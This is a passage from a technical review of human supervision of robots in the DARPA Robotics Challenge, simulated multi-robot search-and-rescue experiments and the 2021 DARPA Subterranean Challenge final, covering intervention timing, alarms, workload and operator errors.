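A near-fall on the second day shows how such a connection affects operators' ability to intervene. The team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University (WPI-CMU) was using an Atlas, a two-legged humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, is the team's own account of the incident.

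As the robot began cutting into the wall with the drill, its right forearm failed mechanically. The uncontrolled arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The robot's software estimated the force of the push and calculated that the robot was about to lose its balance. It cancelled all planned arm movements and froze the robot in its current pose, but left the balance controller running. An operator then manually returned the robot to a safe posture.

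The calculation predicts where the robot's weight is heading:

*CCP* = *c* + *v* × √(*z*/*g*) + Δ

Here *c* is the point on the ground below the robot's centre of mass, *v* is that point's speed, *z* is the height of the centre of mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and Δ is a correction for outside forces such as the push from the drill. The result is the "corrected capture point". While this point is well inside the area covered by the feet, the robot can stay upright without taking a step. WPI-CMU's software triggered the freeze when the point left a safe zone set some way inside that area. An alarm based on position alone would have come too late, because a robot can still be upright when it is already moving too fast to stop.

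The same model gives a rough estimate of the time available to respond. Once the point has passed the edge of the feet, its distance from the edge grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(*z*/*g*) seconds. With the centre of mass one metre up (an assumed round figure), that is every 0.32 seconds. An overshoot of 1 centimetre then becomes 10 centimetres in about 0.7 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to read an alarm, let alone choose a response.

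What the operator saw has to be inferred from the rules. Cutting the wall was an indoor task, so if the run was less than 45 minutes old, the next image could have been up to 30 seconds away. The slow link could have carried a warning sooner, and the push may have built up over a few seconds while the robot could still recover. Even if both were true, the operator would have had only a few seconds to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do, using numbers and an old image, so a command would probably have come too late.

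The freeze lengthened *T*(harm), the other side of the inequality. With the robot standing still and balancing, harm was no longer seconds away, and the operator could wait for a fresh picture. The team's plot of the episode covers one minute and includes both the freeze and the start of the manual recovery, so the operator took less than a minute to step in, which is slow for catching a fall but adequate for recovering a robot that has stopped falling.

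A freeze of this kind differs from an emergency stop. The rules required every robot to have a wireless emergency stop, and on Momaro it halted all commands to the motors. A four-legged robot may well stay standing after that, but a two-legged robot falls over if it stops balancing.

### When a person was quick enough, and when nobody was

On the first day, WPI-CMU's operators caught an error in time. Their robot was crossing tilted cinder blocks when it put its left foot down across two blocks instead of on one. The operators quickly noticed, stopped it and worked out a recovery. It helped that they had chosen a pace of one step every four seconds so that the robot could pause at any point, and that a camera on its knee showed where the foot had landed. The blackouts had probably ended by then too, since the rubble was the next-to-last task and this run took almost the full hour.

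A robot called CHIMP crashed its car on the second day after losing contact during the driving task, when the link was supposed to be fully open. Atkeson and colleagues point out that it could easily have stopped on its own if its team had programmed it to. Their own robot stood in front of the stairs for at least six minutes that day because DARPA's link had failed, and they too had prepared no fallback behaviour. The teams had planned for the bad indoor connection that the organisers had announced, but not for losing the link elsewhere.

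The robot from the Florida institute IHMC, which finished second, lost its balance after completing its tasks. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, the operators started a victory walk on the platform at the top of the stairs. A hip damaged in the previous day's falls made the robot lurch to one side. The crowd saw this and yelled, but the operators in the garage could not hear them.

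### How much was the operators' fault?

Atkeson and colleagues asked all the teams to report voluntarily what had gone wrong and why, and compared the answers with video of the runs. Operators on each of the top six teams had made at least one major error, meaning one that led to a fall, a reset by hand, a long delay or a failed task. Before the contest the researchers had thought that the robots were the problem, but afterwards they thought it was the operators, who were also the source of the robots' best performances.

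The six-out-of-six result counts teams, so it can't show what share of falls or failed tasks operators caused. It therefore doesn't support the claim that "most failures were human error", which is how it is often remembered. The same reports describe many other causes. Three leading Atlas teams had software bugs that months of testing had missed, and one of these bugs contributed to an IHMC fall on the stairs. A Japanese robot's estimate of the ground level was off by 4 centimetres, and it fell. Atlas forearms failed so often that WPI-CMU rarely had two working at once.

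The authors also had a stake in the answer. Carnegie Mellon was involved in both WPI-CMU and CHIMP, and the two teams disagreed about whether CHIMP had fallen because it went too fast. The reports contained no sign that any robot fell because of its speed. Operators did seem to perform worse when hurried, making mistakes even after months of practice.

The second post-mortem, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), was by outside observers. Norton, Ober and colleagues recorded attempts, times and critical incidents and compared them with each team's way of working. Boston Engineering's later account of the study covers 20 of the 23 teams, which the observers watched both on the course and in the control rooms. They split each task into smaller steps so that they could analyse opening the door, for example, separately from walking through it.

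Observers who had watched the operators at work found little correlation between a robot's autonomy and its success. IWL, working from the network control room, had guessed that autonomy helped, because the more successful robots tended to send the least data. The observers' evidence is better, because a team can also send little data when its operators are good at working from old images, and only the observers had seen the operators at work.

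Crew size showed no clear effect either. The observers still advised teams to use fewer operators or to divide the work strictly by function, so that whoever was in control knew what was going on. Of the interface choices they compared, only simulating a movement on screen before the robot carried it out had a statistically significant effect. Among highly trained teams, those that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. Combining camera, laser and robot pose in one display also seemed to help, but 19 of the 20 teams did it, leaving only one team for comparison.

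The robot's body mattered a great deal. Seven teams had robots that could stand on four legs, wheels or tracks without actively balancing.

| Measure | Robots that stood by themselves | Robots that had to balance |
|---|---|---|
| Falls per attempt while moving about | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Falls per attempt while handling objects | 0% | 6.7% |
| Failed attempts at the door | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Time to turn the valve, as a share of the average | 50% | 122% |

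These comparisons treat every attempt as independent, though many came from the same few teams, so their statistical results are less certain than they look. Also, two of the seven self-standing robots scored nothing. Still, four of the top five teams had such robots, and each fall could bring a ten-minute penalty. CHIMP, which could switch from two limbs to four, fell in the doorway, got up unaided and finished the task, which no walking humanoid that fell managed to do.

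### Fast protection on board, and its limits

People usually conclude from the contest that robots need their own fast protective functions. The drill episode supports this about as well as a single case can. At the rehearsal, the same software had stopped WPI-CMU's robot when its head caught on a door frame. IHMC's simpler version beeped at the operator when the robot's balance was off by about 2 centimetres and stopped the arms at 4. The team credited it with preventing some falls. Bainbridge's rule that a process failing within seconds needs an automatic response applies here. Because the operator could wait up to half a minute for the next picture, that response has to run on the robot.

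WPI-CMU was the only team to try every task in both runs without a fall or a reset, but this is limited evidence that automatic protection prevents falls. Its robot also walked slowly and had cameras on its knees, and nobody can say whether the protection, the slow pace or the cameras made the difference. IHMC's robot had automatic protection too and fell twice on the first day. Its automatic stop monitored balance while the arms were working, and at least one of the falls happened on the stairs.

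Freezing also works better against some dangers than others. WPI-CMU's method assumed that the robot had caused the push itself, in which case it makes sense to stop pushing, but stopping wouldn't protect the robot from a collapsing wall. Falls are harder to predict mid-stride, when the balance point moves around even in normal walking. Both MIT and WPI-CMU switched off their automatic protection while the robot climbed out of the car, because they couldn't find a reliable way to recover in such a cramped position. WPI-CMU would have relied on an operator there. Its robot got out safely every time, but the TRACLabs Atlas fell at the end of the same task, in what IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* judged the most disastrous fall of the finals.

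### Checking the operator's commands

The other lesson usually drawn is that operators need better checks on their own commands. The best-supported example is simulating a command before executing it, though the observers did not assign simulation to teams at random, and the teams that used it may have been more careful in general. Among the teams with the most advanced techniques, those that simulated first completed more tasks but also had more incidents, perhaps because they attempted harder things.

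A preview can only catch errors that appear in the model. When the 3D scan was stale, the simulated hand could close around the valve in the model while the real valve was somewhere else. A preview would not have helped WPI-CMU's robot either, because the command to start cutting was correct and the failure was a broken forearm. Software checks are better at catching slips such as skipping a step when changing the robot's mode, which Boston Engineering lists among the causes of critical errors. They can refuse a command that is invalid in the robot's current state.

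Atkeson and colleagues wanted interfaces with as few options as possible, ideally a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. But the teams' operators wanted to switch quickly between selecting a whole task, adjusting a single footstep and moving one joint, and WPI-CMU used direct teleoperation for the surprise tasks. Two buttons are enough only when the robot already has the right behaviour stored, and someone had to invent a recovery for the straddled cinder blocks.

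The two lessons can also conflict. IHMC found that with the automatic stop, its operators no longer had to preview every movement and check three times for collisions, which reduced their workload and saved time. But the stop covered only one kind of danger, and an operator who gets out of the habit of checking loses protection against the others. Fast onboard protection therefore shouldn't be a reason to drop the checks.

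### What has changed since

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) follows IHMC's work from teleoperation in the DARPA contest to a fully electric humanoid called Alex. By early 2026 Alex could go through doors repeatedly and fully automatically, and in March the team adapted its door behaviour to a break room door. The software includes fallbacks for when an action goes wrong, and an operator can edit the robot's behaviour while the system is running.

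The failure rates at the door in 2015 are a poor guide to what a good humanoid can do with a door today. They also don't measure performance in rescue work, since the teams knew the tasks in advance and had practised on replicas. Calvert's tests involved doors, tables and objects to sort, so they don't show how such a robot would cope with rubble or a connection that drops for half a minute. His list of what a good system needs still includes letting the operator observe, predict and direct the robot.

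The calculation from the drill episode is less dated, because tall robots still fall just as fast. The operators in 2015 had the advantage of watching only one robot.

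## One operator and many robots: experiments in simulated search and rescue

A supervisor who watches one robot can fail to intervene in time because the link is slow or she notices a problem late. With six robots, she can also fail because she is busy. If two get stuck within the same minute, one waits while she frees the other. The waiting robot may have a perfect link and a fault that takes seconds to fix, but its time in the queue still counts against *T*(harm).

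Most of the evidence on how one operator supervises many robots comes from studies of simulated searches published between 2008 and 2018, many of them by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh. People still drive most rescue robots by remote control, so the experiments involve a way of working that crews have hardly adopted.

### How many robots one person can manage

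The usual estimate goes back to two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without human attention. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long a person needs to bring it back to an acceptable level once it has dropped below. The number of robots she can keep going, which they call fan-out, is

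*N* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

The 1 stands for the robot she is dealing with, and *NT*/*IT* is the number of other robots she can attend to before the first one needs her again. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues developed a way to measure neglect tolerance by giving people a secondary task, and used it to find the largest team a person could manage.

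Neglect time is less fixed than the formula implies. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often stepped in before the robot had detected a problem, for instance when they saw it heading into a dead end. Someone who distrusts the robot will step in even sooner. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by making the robot drive more slowly, without improving the search.

The bigger problem is that the formula has the robots politely taking turns. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time, *WT*, during which a robot needs help and nobody is giving it any:

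*N* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

A robot waits either because the supervisor is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot explores for 300 seconds before it gets stuck and takes 60 seconds to free. The simple formula gives a team of six robots. But if the times between breakdowns and the repair times vary randomly, as in the standard queueing model of one mechanic looking after several machines, a robot in a team of six waits about 85 seconds on average for the supervisor's attention, even if she notices every fault immediately. Smaller teams have shorter queues, so the formula should be solved for the team size at which it agrees with the queue.

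| What the robot waits for | Average wait | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 s | 300/60 + 1 = 6 |
| The queue in a team of four | 39 s | 300/99 + 1 = 4.0 |
| The queue in a team of three, and a minute before she notices | 83 s | 300/143 + 1 = 3.1 |

Accounting for waiting time roughly halves the number of robots the supervisor in this example can handle. Cummings and Mitchell meant even the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a prediction. They cite studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time did significantly worse, and six robots would keep this supervisor busy about 80% of the time.

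### The faults nobody noticed

Cummings and Mitchell also measured the waits. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on strike missions against air defences. The task was very different from rescue work, but the software logged why each drone was waiting. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because of queueing and 264 seconds because of faults that nobody had noticed. In the busier sessions, unnoticed faults made up 72% of all waiting, counting the time people spent working out a solution. Including the waits in the formula cut the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software aid.

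The 36% figure is for the most automated version, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted times when several drones would soon need attention and suggested schedule changes. People using it focused so much on resolving future scheduling conflicts that they lost track of drones that already needed attention.

Only three people used each version, so the comparison between aids is weak. The researchers also counted a fault as unnoticed whenever the person was doing nothing while a drone needed help, which would include someone who had seen the problem and was thinking about it. Even so, the large gap between 35 and 264 seconds suggests that knowing where to look would have helped these operators more than a shorter queue.

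### Four, eight and twelve robots

The rescue experiments used USARSim, a simulator that reproduces wheeled robots, their camera images and their laser maps. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) compared people in charge of four, eight and twelve robots in an urban search task. Performance rose from four robots to eight and fell from eight to twelve. As the team grew, workload increased and each robot contributed less. The researchers put the limit for direct human control between eight and twelve robots.

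Olsen and Goodrich had expected performance to level off once a person had too many robots. Instead, adding the last four robots made the team perform worse. The operator's limited attention is the likely reason, given the rising workload, but Olsen and Goodrich also describe a limit unrelated to the operator, which arises when robots crowd a space and get in each other's way. Team totals alone can't distinguish between these two causes.

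Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009), in *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots*, tried to find out which part of the job was using up the attention. In the full task, participants both chose the robots' paths and steered their cameras to look for victims, and the study separated exploring from looking. On the full task Wang and colleagues report the same rise and fall. (The two papers share most of their authors and describe the result in nearly the same words, so they may not be independent confirmations.)

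Path planning is the easier part to automate. In *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning* (Scerri, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2010), robots planned their own routes while people watched the video. Overall performance was significantly better, but workload did not fall significantly. In *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and Chien, 2011), two people controlled 24 robots, either taking 12 each or sharing the whole pool. Automatic path planning again improved performance, but the researchers saw signs that it weakened situation awareness, the same trade-off seen in the out-of-the-loop experiments.

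*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022), which used real robots, cites a figure of four to eight semi-autonomous robots per operator. Such numbers are hard to turn into a fixed limit, like one a drone rule might set on aircraft per person, because they depend on how often the robots need help and what else the operator has to do.

### What a reliable alarm is worth

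If unnoticed faults cause most of the waiting, the obvious remedy is to have robots report their own faults. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* with 30 people from the Pittsburgh university community. Each participant ran three 15-minute searches of a simulated office with six robots. The robots followed set paths and got stuck at set points, and the participant then had to drive the stuck robot manually to its next waypoint. One search had no alarms. In another, a panel showed the state of every robot. In the remaining search, the panel showed one alarm at a time, in order of arrival, and held back the next until the participant had dealt with it.

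| Total over a search | No alarms | All alarms shown | One alarm at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the person selected a faulty robot | 1,210 s | 933 s | 1,120 s |
| Time before the person selected a robot with a victim in view | 1,559 s | 1,303 s | 1,548 s |

Six robots working for 15 minutes give a total of 5,400 robot-seconds. Robots spent about 22% of this time faulty and waiting for the supervisor to select them when no alarms were shown, and about 17% when all alarms were shown. The alarms helped, but only modestly given that they worked perfectly. An alarm can alert the supervisor to a fault while she is still busy driving another robot.

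People with the full panel also got to victims sooner, even though the alarms did not indicate victims. This was presumably because they spent less time looking for stuck robots. Once they had selected the robot, they took slightly longer to mark a victim on the map, 17.6 seconds against 14.9 without alarms. Lewis and colleagues treat that interval as a sign of how well people understood a robot's surroundings. Their summary of effects reverses this result, but the reported times are clear. The alarms made no difference to the area searched, the number of victims found or the workload.

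### Choosing which robot comes next

Software can also decide the order in which a person helps the robots. If one repair takes 20 seconds and another takes 100, doing the short one first means the other robot waits 20 seconds instead of 100. This rule, called "shortest job first", gets the most robots moving again in a given time. Lewis and colleagues wanted to know whether people could follow it without losing efficiency.

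Thirty people took part, this time with eight robots and four kinds of fault: a robot stuck on an obstacle, a frozen camera, a control delay of 2 to 3 seconds, and a map position that stopped updating. The map fault took the longest to fix.

| Average per search | All alarms shown | Shortest job first | In order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults put right | 17.8 | 17 | 15.7 |
| Victims who appeared on camera but whom the person never marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
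| Wrong victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |

People who could choose for themselves repaired the most robots and overlooked the most victims. The number of victims found was the same under all three arrangements, so these results don't show that any of them would have saved more people.

The research group's conclusions from this trial changed over time. In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) thought the results suggested that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. Lewis and colleagues later considered both experiments together and concluded that the results had failed to confirm this, because people worked less efficiently when the software chose for them. In a reanalysis, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues attribute the problem to people's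 difficulty in following guidance in the form they receive it. The later reading seems to fit the repair figures better, though shortest job first was not the worst arrangement on any measure.

Shortest job first also ignores danger, which is a more basic fault in real rescue work. An operator following it would fix a robot with a frozen camera in an empty corridor before one that had lost its map position next to a casualty, if the camera was quicker to fix. This couldn't matter in the simulation, where a stopped robot hurt nobody, but in a collapsed building the operator would have to rank robots by the time left before harm as well as by repair time.

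### How an alarm can make things worse

Without alarms, a supervisor has to check every camera in turn, and she finds a stuck robot when she gets to it. Alarms let her do other things until one goes off, which saves time as long as the system detects every fault. If it misses one, she gets no alarm and is no longer doing the camera checks that would have revealed it.

An example with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose an operator who checks the robots regularly finds a fault after 60 seconds on average. If she relies on an alarm instead, she finds a fault after 10 seconds when it sounds and after 180 when it doesn't, because she has stopped checking. An alarm that catches 90% of faults cuts the average to 27 seconds, but one that catches half raises it to 95. An alarm has to catch about 71% of faults to do as well as regular checks. Even with the 90% alarm, one fault in ten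 goes unnoticed for three times as long as it would have with no alarm, and that fault may be the one that endangers a survivor.

False alarms also cause delay. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 paper in the journal Human Factors, explains that designers typically set alert thresholds low because they assume a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. Too many false alarms then produce a "cry-wolf effect", in which people ignore the system's advice. A supervisor who expects another false alarm will finish what she is doing before she looks, and each healthy robot she checks makes the others wait longer.

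*Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest test of the missed-fault problem. The researchers gave 48 students six robots each and an alarm system that reported either 90% or 50% of faults, and told them beforehand that the system was imperfect. Each robot's path contained four faults and ten visible victims. Half the students saw the state of all the robots, and half saw one alarm at a time, with the shortest job first.

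With the better alarms, students fixed more faults, so the robots kept moving and more victims came into view. However, they marked a smaller share of those victims. With the poor alarms and the full panel, students used the robots' cameras more often and marked a larger share of the victims who came into view. Students who saw one alarm at a time worked mostly from the cameras, and the quality of the alarms made little difference to how they behaved.

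These results support part of the mechanism. People checked less for themselves when the alarms were good, and that habit would let a fault the alarms missed go unnoticed. They also adapted when the alarms were bad, so the 50% system may do less damage than my arithmetic above implies, and the 90% system may be the more dangerous one.

These experiments did not test whether a faulty robot waits longer with an unreliable alarm than with none. Chien and colleagues had no group without alarms and did not report how long faults went unnoticed. Lewis and colleagues included such a group and reported those times, but their alarms never failed. Neither study included false alarms. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* varied both misses and false alarms with four simulated ground robots, but its unreliable automation gave advice on changing the robots'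 routes rather than warnings of faults.

### Students, simulated offices and older robots

The participants in the alarm experiments had no earlier experience of controlling robots, and they trained for 15 or 20 minutes. A professional would probably free a stuck robot faster and might judge an alarm better. On the other hand, the sessions lasted only a quarter of an hour, too short for the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described. The building was an office with chairs and desks in the way, the victims stayed where they were, and a person could almost always drive a stuck robot out. In rubble, some faults have no remedy at a distance, and a supervisor could spend her whole attention on a robot that will never move again. (The simulated control panel had a "Dead" button for writing one off.)

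The autonomy is also dated. A robot that can back out of a corner by itself needs help less often, so neglect time should be longer today, though this increases the number of robots one person can supervise by less than the simple formula predicts. If the robot in the worked example could run unattended for 30 minutes instead of 5, the formula would give 31 robots. But if a supervisor whose robots hardly ever fail takes five minutes to notice a failure, the corrected estimate is 1,800/360 + 1, or six, before accounting for queueing.

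No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how long faults go unnoticed when one person supervises many rescue robots or drones running current software. The DARPA Subterranean Challenge is a better source of evidence on real machines. In its 2021 final, each team of robots sent underground had one human supervisor.

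## The DARPA Subterranean Challenge final of 2021: one supervisor for a team of robots

In the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year DARPA contest, robots searched tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for signs of people. Eight teams competed in the final in September 2021, in the Mega Cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, on a course that combined all three settings. The objects they had to find included heated mannequins in place of survivors, backpacks, helmets, mobile phones and pockets of carbon dioxide (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023, *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*). In the deciding run, which lasted 60 minutes, a team scored a point for each of the 40 objects it identified and located to within 5 metres. The teams did not know the course when they arrived, but two 30-minute preliminary runs had shown them some of its traps before the deciding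 run.

Only one person per team could communicate with the robots. A crew of four could help set up the hardware but had no access to the robots' data or controls (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022, *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*). Radio signals travel poorly underground, so the robots dropped relays as they went, building a network that passed messages back to the entrance. Robots that went beyond this network had to operate autonomously, because the supervisor could no longer see or command them.

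CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 each found 23 objects, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, came third with 18, followed by Explorer with 17 and CoSTAR with 13. The other three teams found 7, 2 and 2.

### MARBLE's five interventions

MARBLE's engineers called their approach "autonomy-first". They assumed that contact would be intermittent at best, so each robot had to explore, avoid its teammates and bring back its finds without human input. The supervisor would improve the search whenever there was a link. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) write in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* that the team sent in only four robots because a larger fleet might have left the supervisor unable to deal with any one robot's problems. Two were Spots, four-legged robots from Boston Dynamics, labelled D01 and D02 in the log.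 The other two, H01 and H02, were wheeled Huskies that also carried the relays.

Each robot's software chose its next action by adding up weights. It always gave weight to exploring, and it gave weight to returning to report once three finds were waiting or five minutes had passed since the first unreported find. A command from the supervisor was added to the same sum, with its own weight so that it could override the rest.

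Apart from launching the robots, the supervisor drove them five times:

| Time in the run | Robot | Duration | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | D02 | 240 s | Enter a narrow cave passage | Succeeded, 2 points |
| 21:54 | D01 | 598 s | Enter a foggy tunnel | Succeeded, 6 points |
| 35:04 | H02 | 24 s | Keep away from the course exit | Succeeded, no points |
| 39:24 | D02 | 200 s | Walk down stairs | Failed |
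| 49:40 | H01 | 21 s | Keep away from the course exit | Succeeded, no points |

(One table in the paper gives six points to the cave and two to the fog, but the text and the log of submitted reports both have it the other way round.)

The supervisor's five interventions in the hour took 1,083 seconds in total, or 30% of the supervisor's time. The longest, which dealt with the fog, took ten minutes. The supervisor could spend that long on one robot because the other three kept working autonomously.

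The narrow passage led D02 to a small cavern. By minute 22 the team's map had almost stopped growing, and the supervisor drove D01 into the fog. After the supervisor handed control back, D01 explored the tunnel beyond for about eight minutes before it slipped on a rock and fell. In *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, Biggie and Heckman link two clear rises in map coverage, at about 11 and 25 minutes, to these two interventions. The rise at 25 minutes began while the supervisor was still driving. By the end, the robots had explored 48% of the course.

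D02 was on a subway platform, and its software could recognise stairs only from below, partly because its laser scanner could not look steeply downwards. A Spot also has to go down stairs backwards. The supervisor tried to walk D02 down by remote control, but the link kept dropping. One of CSIRO's Spots, however, went down from the platform by itself while out of contact.

The supervisor spotted five of the 18 objects in video from the Spots after the robots' own software had missed them. The team had added this video, at one picture per second, during the final event, when it noticed spare bandwidth. Without it, the supervisor would have had to drive through the fog mostly by the map. The supervisor missed three more objects because of the workload, although pictures or reports of them had reached the supervisor's computer. In one case, D01 stood still for 33 seconds, sending pictures of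 an air vent, while the supervisor was busy with other robots.

### Why the robots stayed out of the cave and the fog

MARBLE's route planner treated each robot as a body with a fixed radius, *r*, and rejected any point closer than *r* to an obstacle. A passage of width *w* was therefore open to the robot only if

*w* ≥ 2*r*

As a made-up example, suppose a robot is 60 centimetres wide and its engineers set *r* to 45 centimetres to be safe. The planner then treats an 80-centimetre passage as closed, although the robot would fit with 10 centimetres to spare on each side. MARBLE's engineers had chosen a cautious radius to reduce the risk of a robot falling over. At the narrow cave, the planner's possible routes stopped at the entrance to the passage.

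According to Biggie and Heckman, possible routes did extend into the foggy tunnel, but the planner favoured places from which the robot was likely to map a lot of new space, and the expected gain in the fog was low. Biggie and colleagues, however, write that the robot could not plan through the fog. They also show that it had a promising route towards an unexplored urban area when the supervisor took over. Biggie and Heckman's explanation seems more convincing, because the recorded planning tree shows routes into the fog.

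The robots were physically able to cope with both places. D02 later walked back out through the narrow passage by itself, and D01's mapping kept working in the fog. The engineers had fixed the radius and the rule on map gain before the run, and the software could not relax them when the situation changed. Only the supervisor could override them, by driving the robot, which needed a better connection than any other override. Sending D02 a waypoint inside the cave would probably not have worked, because the same planner would have handled it with the same radius.

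The supervisor contributed a judgement about risk. Narrow cave passages often open into wider spaces, and this one began near the start of a corridor, so there was probably more to find behind it. By the time of the fog intervention, D01 had few other places to explore, and losing one robot out of four would not have ended the mission. Biggie and Heckman argue that engineers cannot write rules in advance for every such combination of circumstances. They want software that weighs risk using the meaning of what the robot sees, and suggest machine learning as one way to build it.

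Overriding a robot's caution can also go badly, as CSIRO found at a cave test in 2020. Its tracked robots rolled over several times, mostly when an operator took control and forced a robot into places its software was avoiding. Kottege and colleagues concluded that the software now handled such terrain better than a remote driver, because the driver's view was delayed and partial. MARBLE's supervisor took the same kind of risk with D02 and D01 and succeeded both times.

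CSIRO had also worked around both limits that stopped MARBLE's robots. It wrote a second planner for tight gaps, which finely adjusted a robot's position so that one 78 centimetres wide could pass through an 80-centimetre door. Its tracked robots used this planner for about a fifth of their path-following time in the final. CSIRO had tried ranking destinations by how much they were expected to add to the map, but dropped the idea because robots kept passing up small openings in favour of open areas. It then gave all unexplored areas the same value and chose between them by how easy they were to reach.

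MARBLE's two productive interventions made up for weaknesses that another team had already dealt with, which supports the engineers who regard an intervention as a sign of something to fix. But CSIRO's supervisor also gave the robots a great many instructions.

### Instructions that outlast the link

CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency, used directed autonomy. The supervisor could raise or lower the priority of an area on the map, or of everything beyond a junction, even when nobody knew what was there.

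In each preliminary run, a Spot robot lost contact in the urban section and fell on the train tracks within ten minutes, and the supervisor could do nothing to prevent it. In the final, the supervisor lowered the priority of the area leading to the tracks before the Spot called Bluey went out of range. Bluey explored the subway platform alone, took the stairs down to the tunnel, and regained contact after about half an hour. It had met the team's other Spot, Bingo, on the way and brought back some of Bingo's data as well as its own.

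The supervisor had in effect intervened in advance, but only because two robots had already fallen in the same place. A rescue crew at a collapsed building has no preliminary runs in which to discover such hazards.

The log shows how much of each robot's working time it spent in each mode:

| Mode | Rat (tracked) | Bear (tracked) | Bluey (Spot) | Bingo (Spot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring with default priorities | 65.9% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 10.5% |
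| Exploring with the supervisor's priorities | 0% | 0.2% | 31.3% | 72.9% |
| Doing a task the supervisor picked | 4.1% | 15.2% | 41.5% | 0% |
| Going to a waypoint or a place to drop a relay | 17.5% | 55.4% | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| Under remote control | 12.5% | 16.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

These figures measure the robots' time, not the supervisor's effort, which varied widely between modes. A priority stays in force after the supervisor turns to another robot, while remote driving takes continuous attention. The supervisor used remote driving heavily only at the end, when Bear was the last robot still moving. Driving Bear deeper into the cave restored contact with Bluey, which had fallen, and the team scored its last object with 25 seconds left.

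CERBERUS, an international consortium that included ETH Zürich, divided the work by type of robot. Kottege and colleagues describe two versions of its walking robots, one for exploring deep into the course and one for dropping relays. A wheeled vehicle on a cable extended the network further, and drones scouted. Besides bringing back data, robots that lay relays enlarge the area in which a supervisor can intervene.

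### CoSTAR's assistant for the supervisor

CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, tried to reduce the supervisor's workload with a program called Copilot. In an earlier round, a crew member with paper checklists had told the operator what to do next. DARPA then cut the number of people allowed in the staging area from ten to five, and the team wanted software to take over the crew member's job.

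Copilot keeps a list of tasks for each robot, such as switching it on, checking its sensors and sending it in. Setup and launch alone involve about 60 tasks for four robots. Copilot works out a new schedule about every 1.5 seconds, carries out the automated tasks and checks whether they worked. If a task fails, Copilot retries it several times before reporting the failure to the supervisor, who can investigate or order another attempt. The supervisor still decides whether a robot may enter a cave.

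Kaufmann and colleagues found that the first version of Copilot gave the supervisor less to remember but more confirmations to give, so they automated more of the steps. Copilot's scheduling helps with routine work and technical faults. The supervisor still has to make decisions like the one MARBLE's supervisor faced at the narrow cave, but has more time for them. CoSTAR's 13 points are weak evidence of Copilot's value, since the score also depended on the robots, the terrain and luck.

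### What a supervisor could do once a robot was out of contact

No supervisor could send a new command to a robot that had left the network, and the teams had prepared for this differently. MARBLE's robots went on exploring and turned back when they had enough finds to report. CSIRO's robots kept following the priorities they had last received, could return to exchange data, and passed data to one another when they met. Its Spot robots also headed back when their batteries ran low. CoSTAR's Copilot could pass on commands only while a link existed.

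A robot that comes back to report also gives the supervisor another chance to redirect it, but only if it can still move. D01 never got up after its fall, CSIRO lost both of its Spots to falls in the final, and Rat lost one of its tracks on a mine rail. No supervisor prevented these accidents. Every successful intervention in MARBLE's log concerned where a robot should go, a decision that could wait a minute or more, whereas a fall is over in about a second.

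Rat's breakdown also blocked the only remaining route by which Bear could have carried a drone to a large cavern. A supervisor who risks one robot in a narrow passage therefore also risks blocking the way for the others, and in a real rescue perhaps for people.

According to Kottege and colleagues' summary of DARPA's analysis, the human supervisor was both an enabler of the mission and its weak link, because one person's mental workload could limit the whole team.

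### Did the interventions cause the gains?

Biggie and Heckman conclude that human supervision is "still critical for mission success". On the simplest reading of the log, eight of MARBLE's 18 points depended on the cave and fog interventions. Without those interventions, the team would have scored ten points and finished fifth instead of third.

That subtraction probably exaggerates the effect. The supervisor could have spent the 14 minutes of the two drives looking through pictures, and might have found some of the missed objects. D01 also would not have stood still if it really had a route towards an unexplored urban area.

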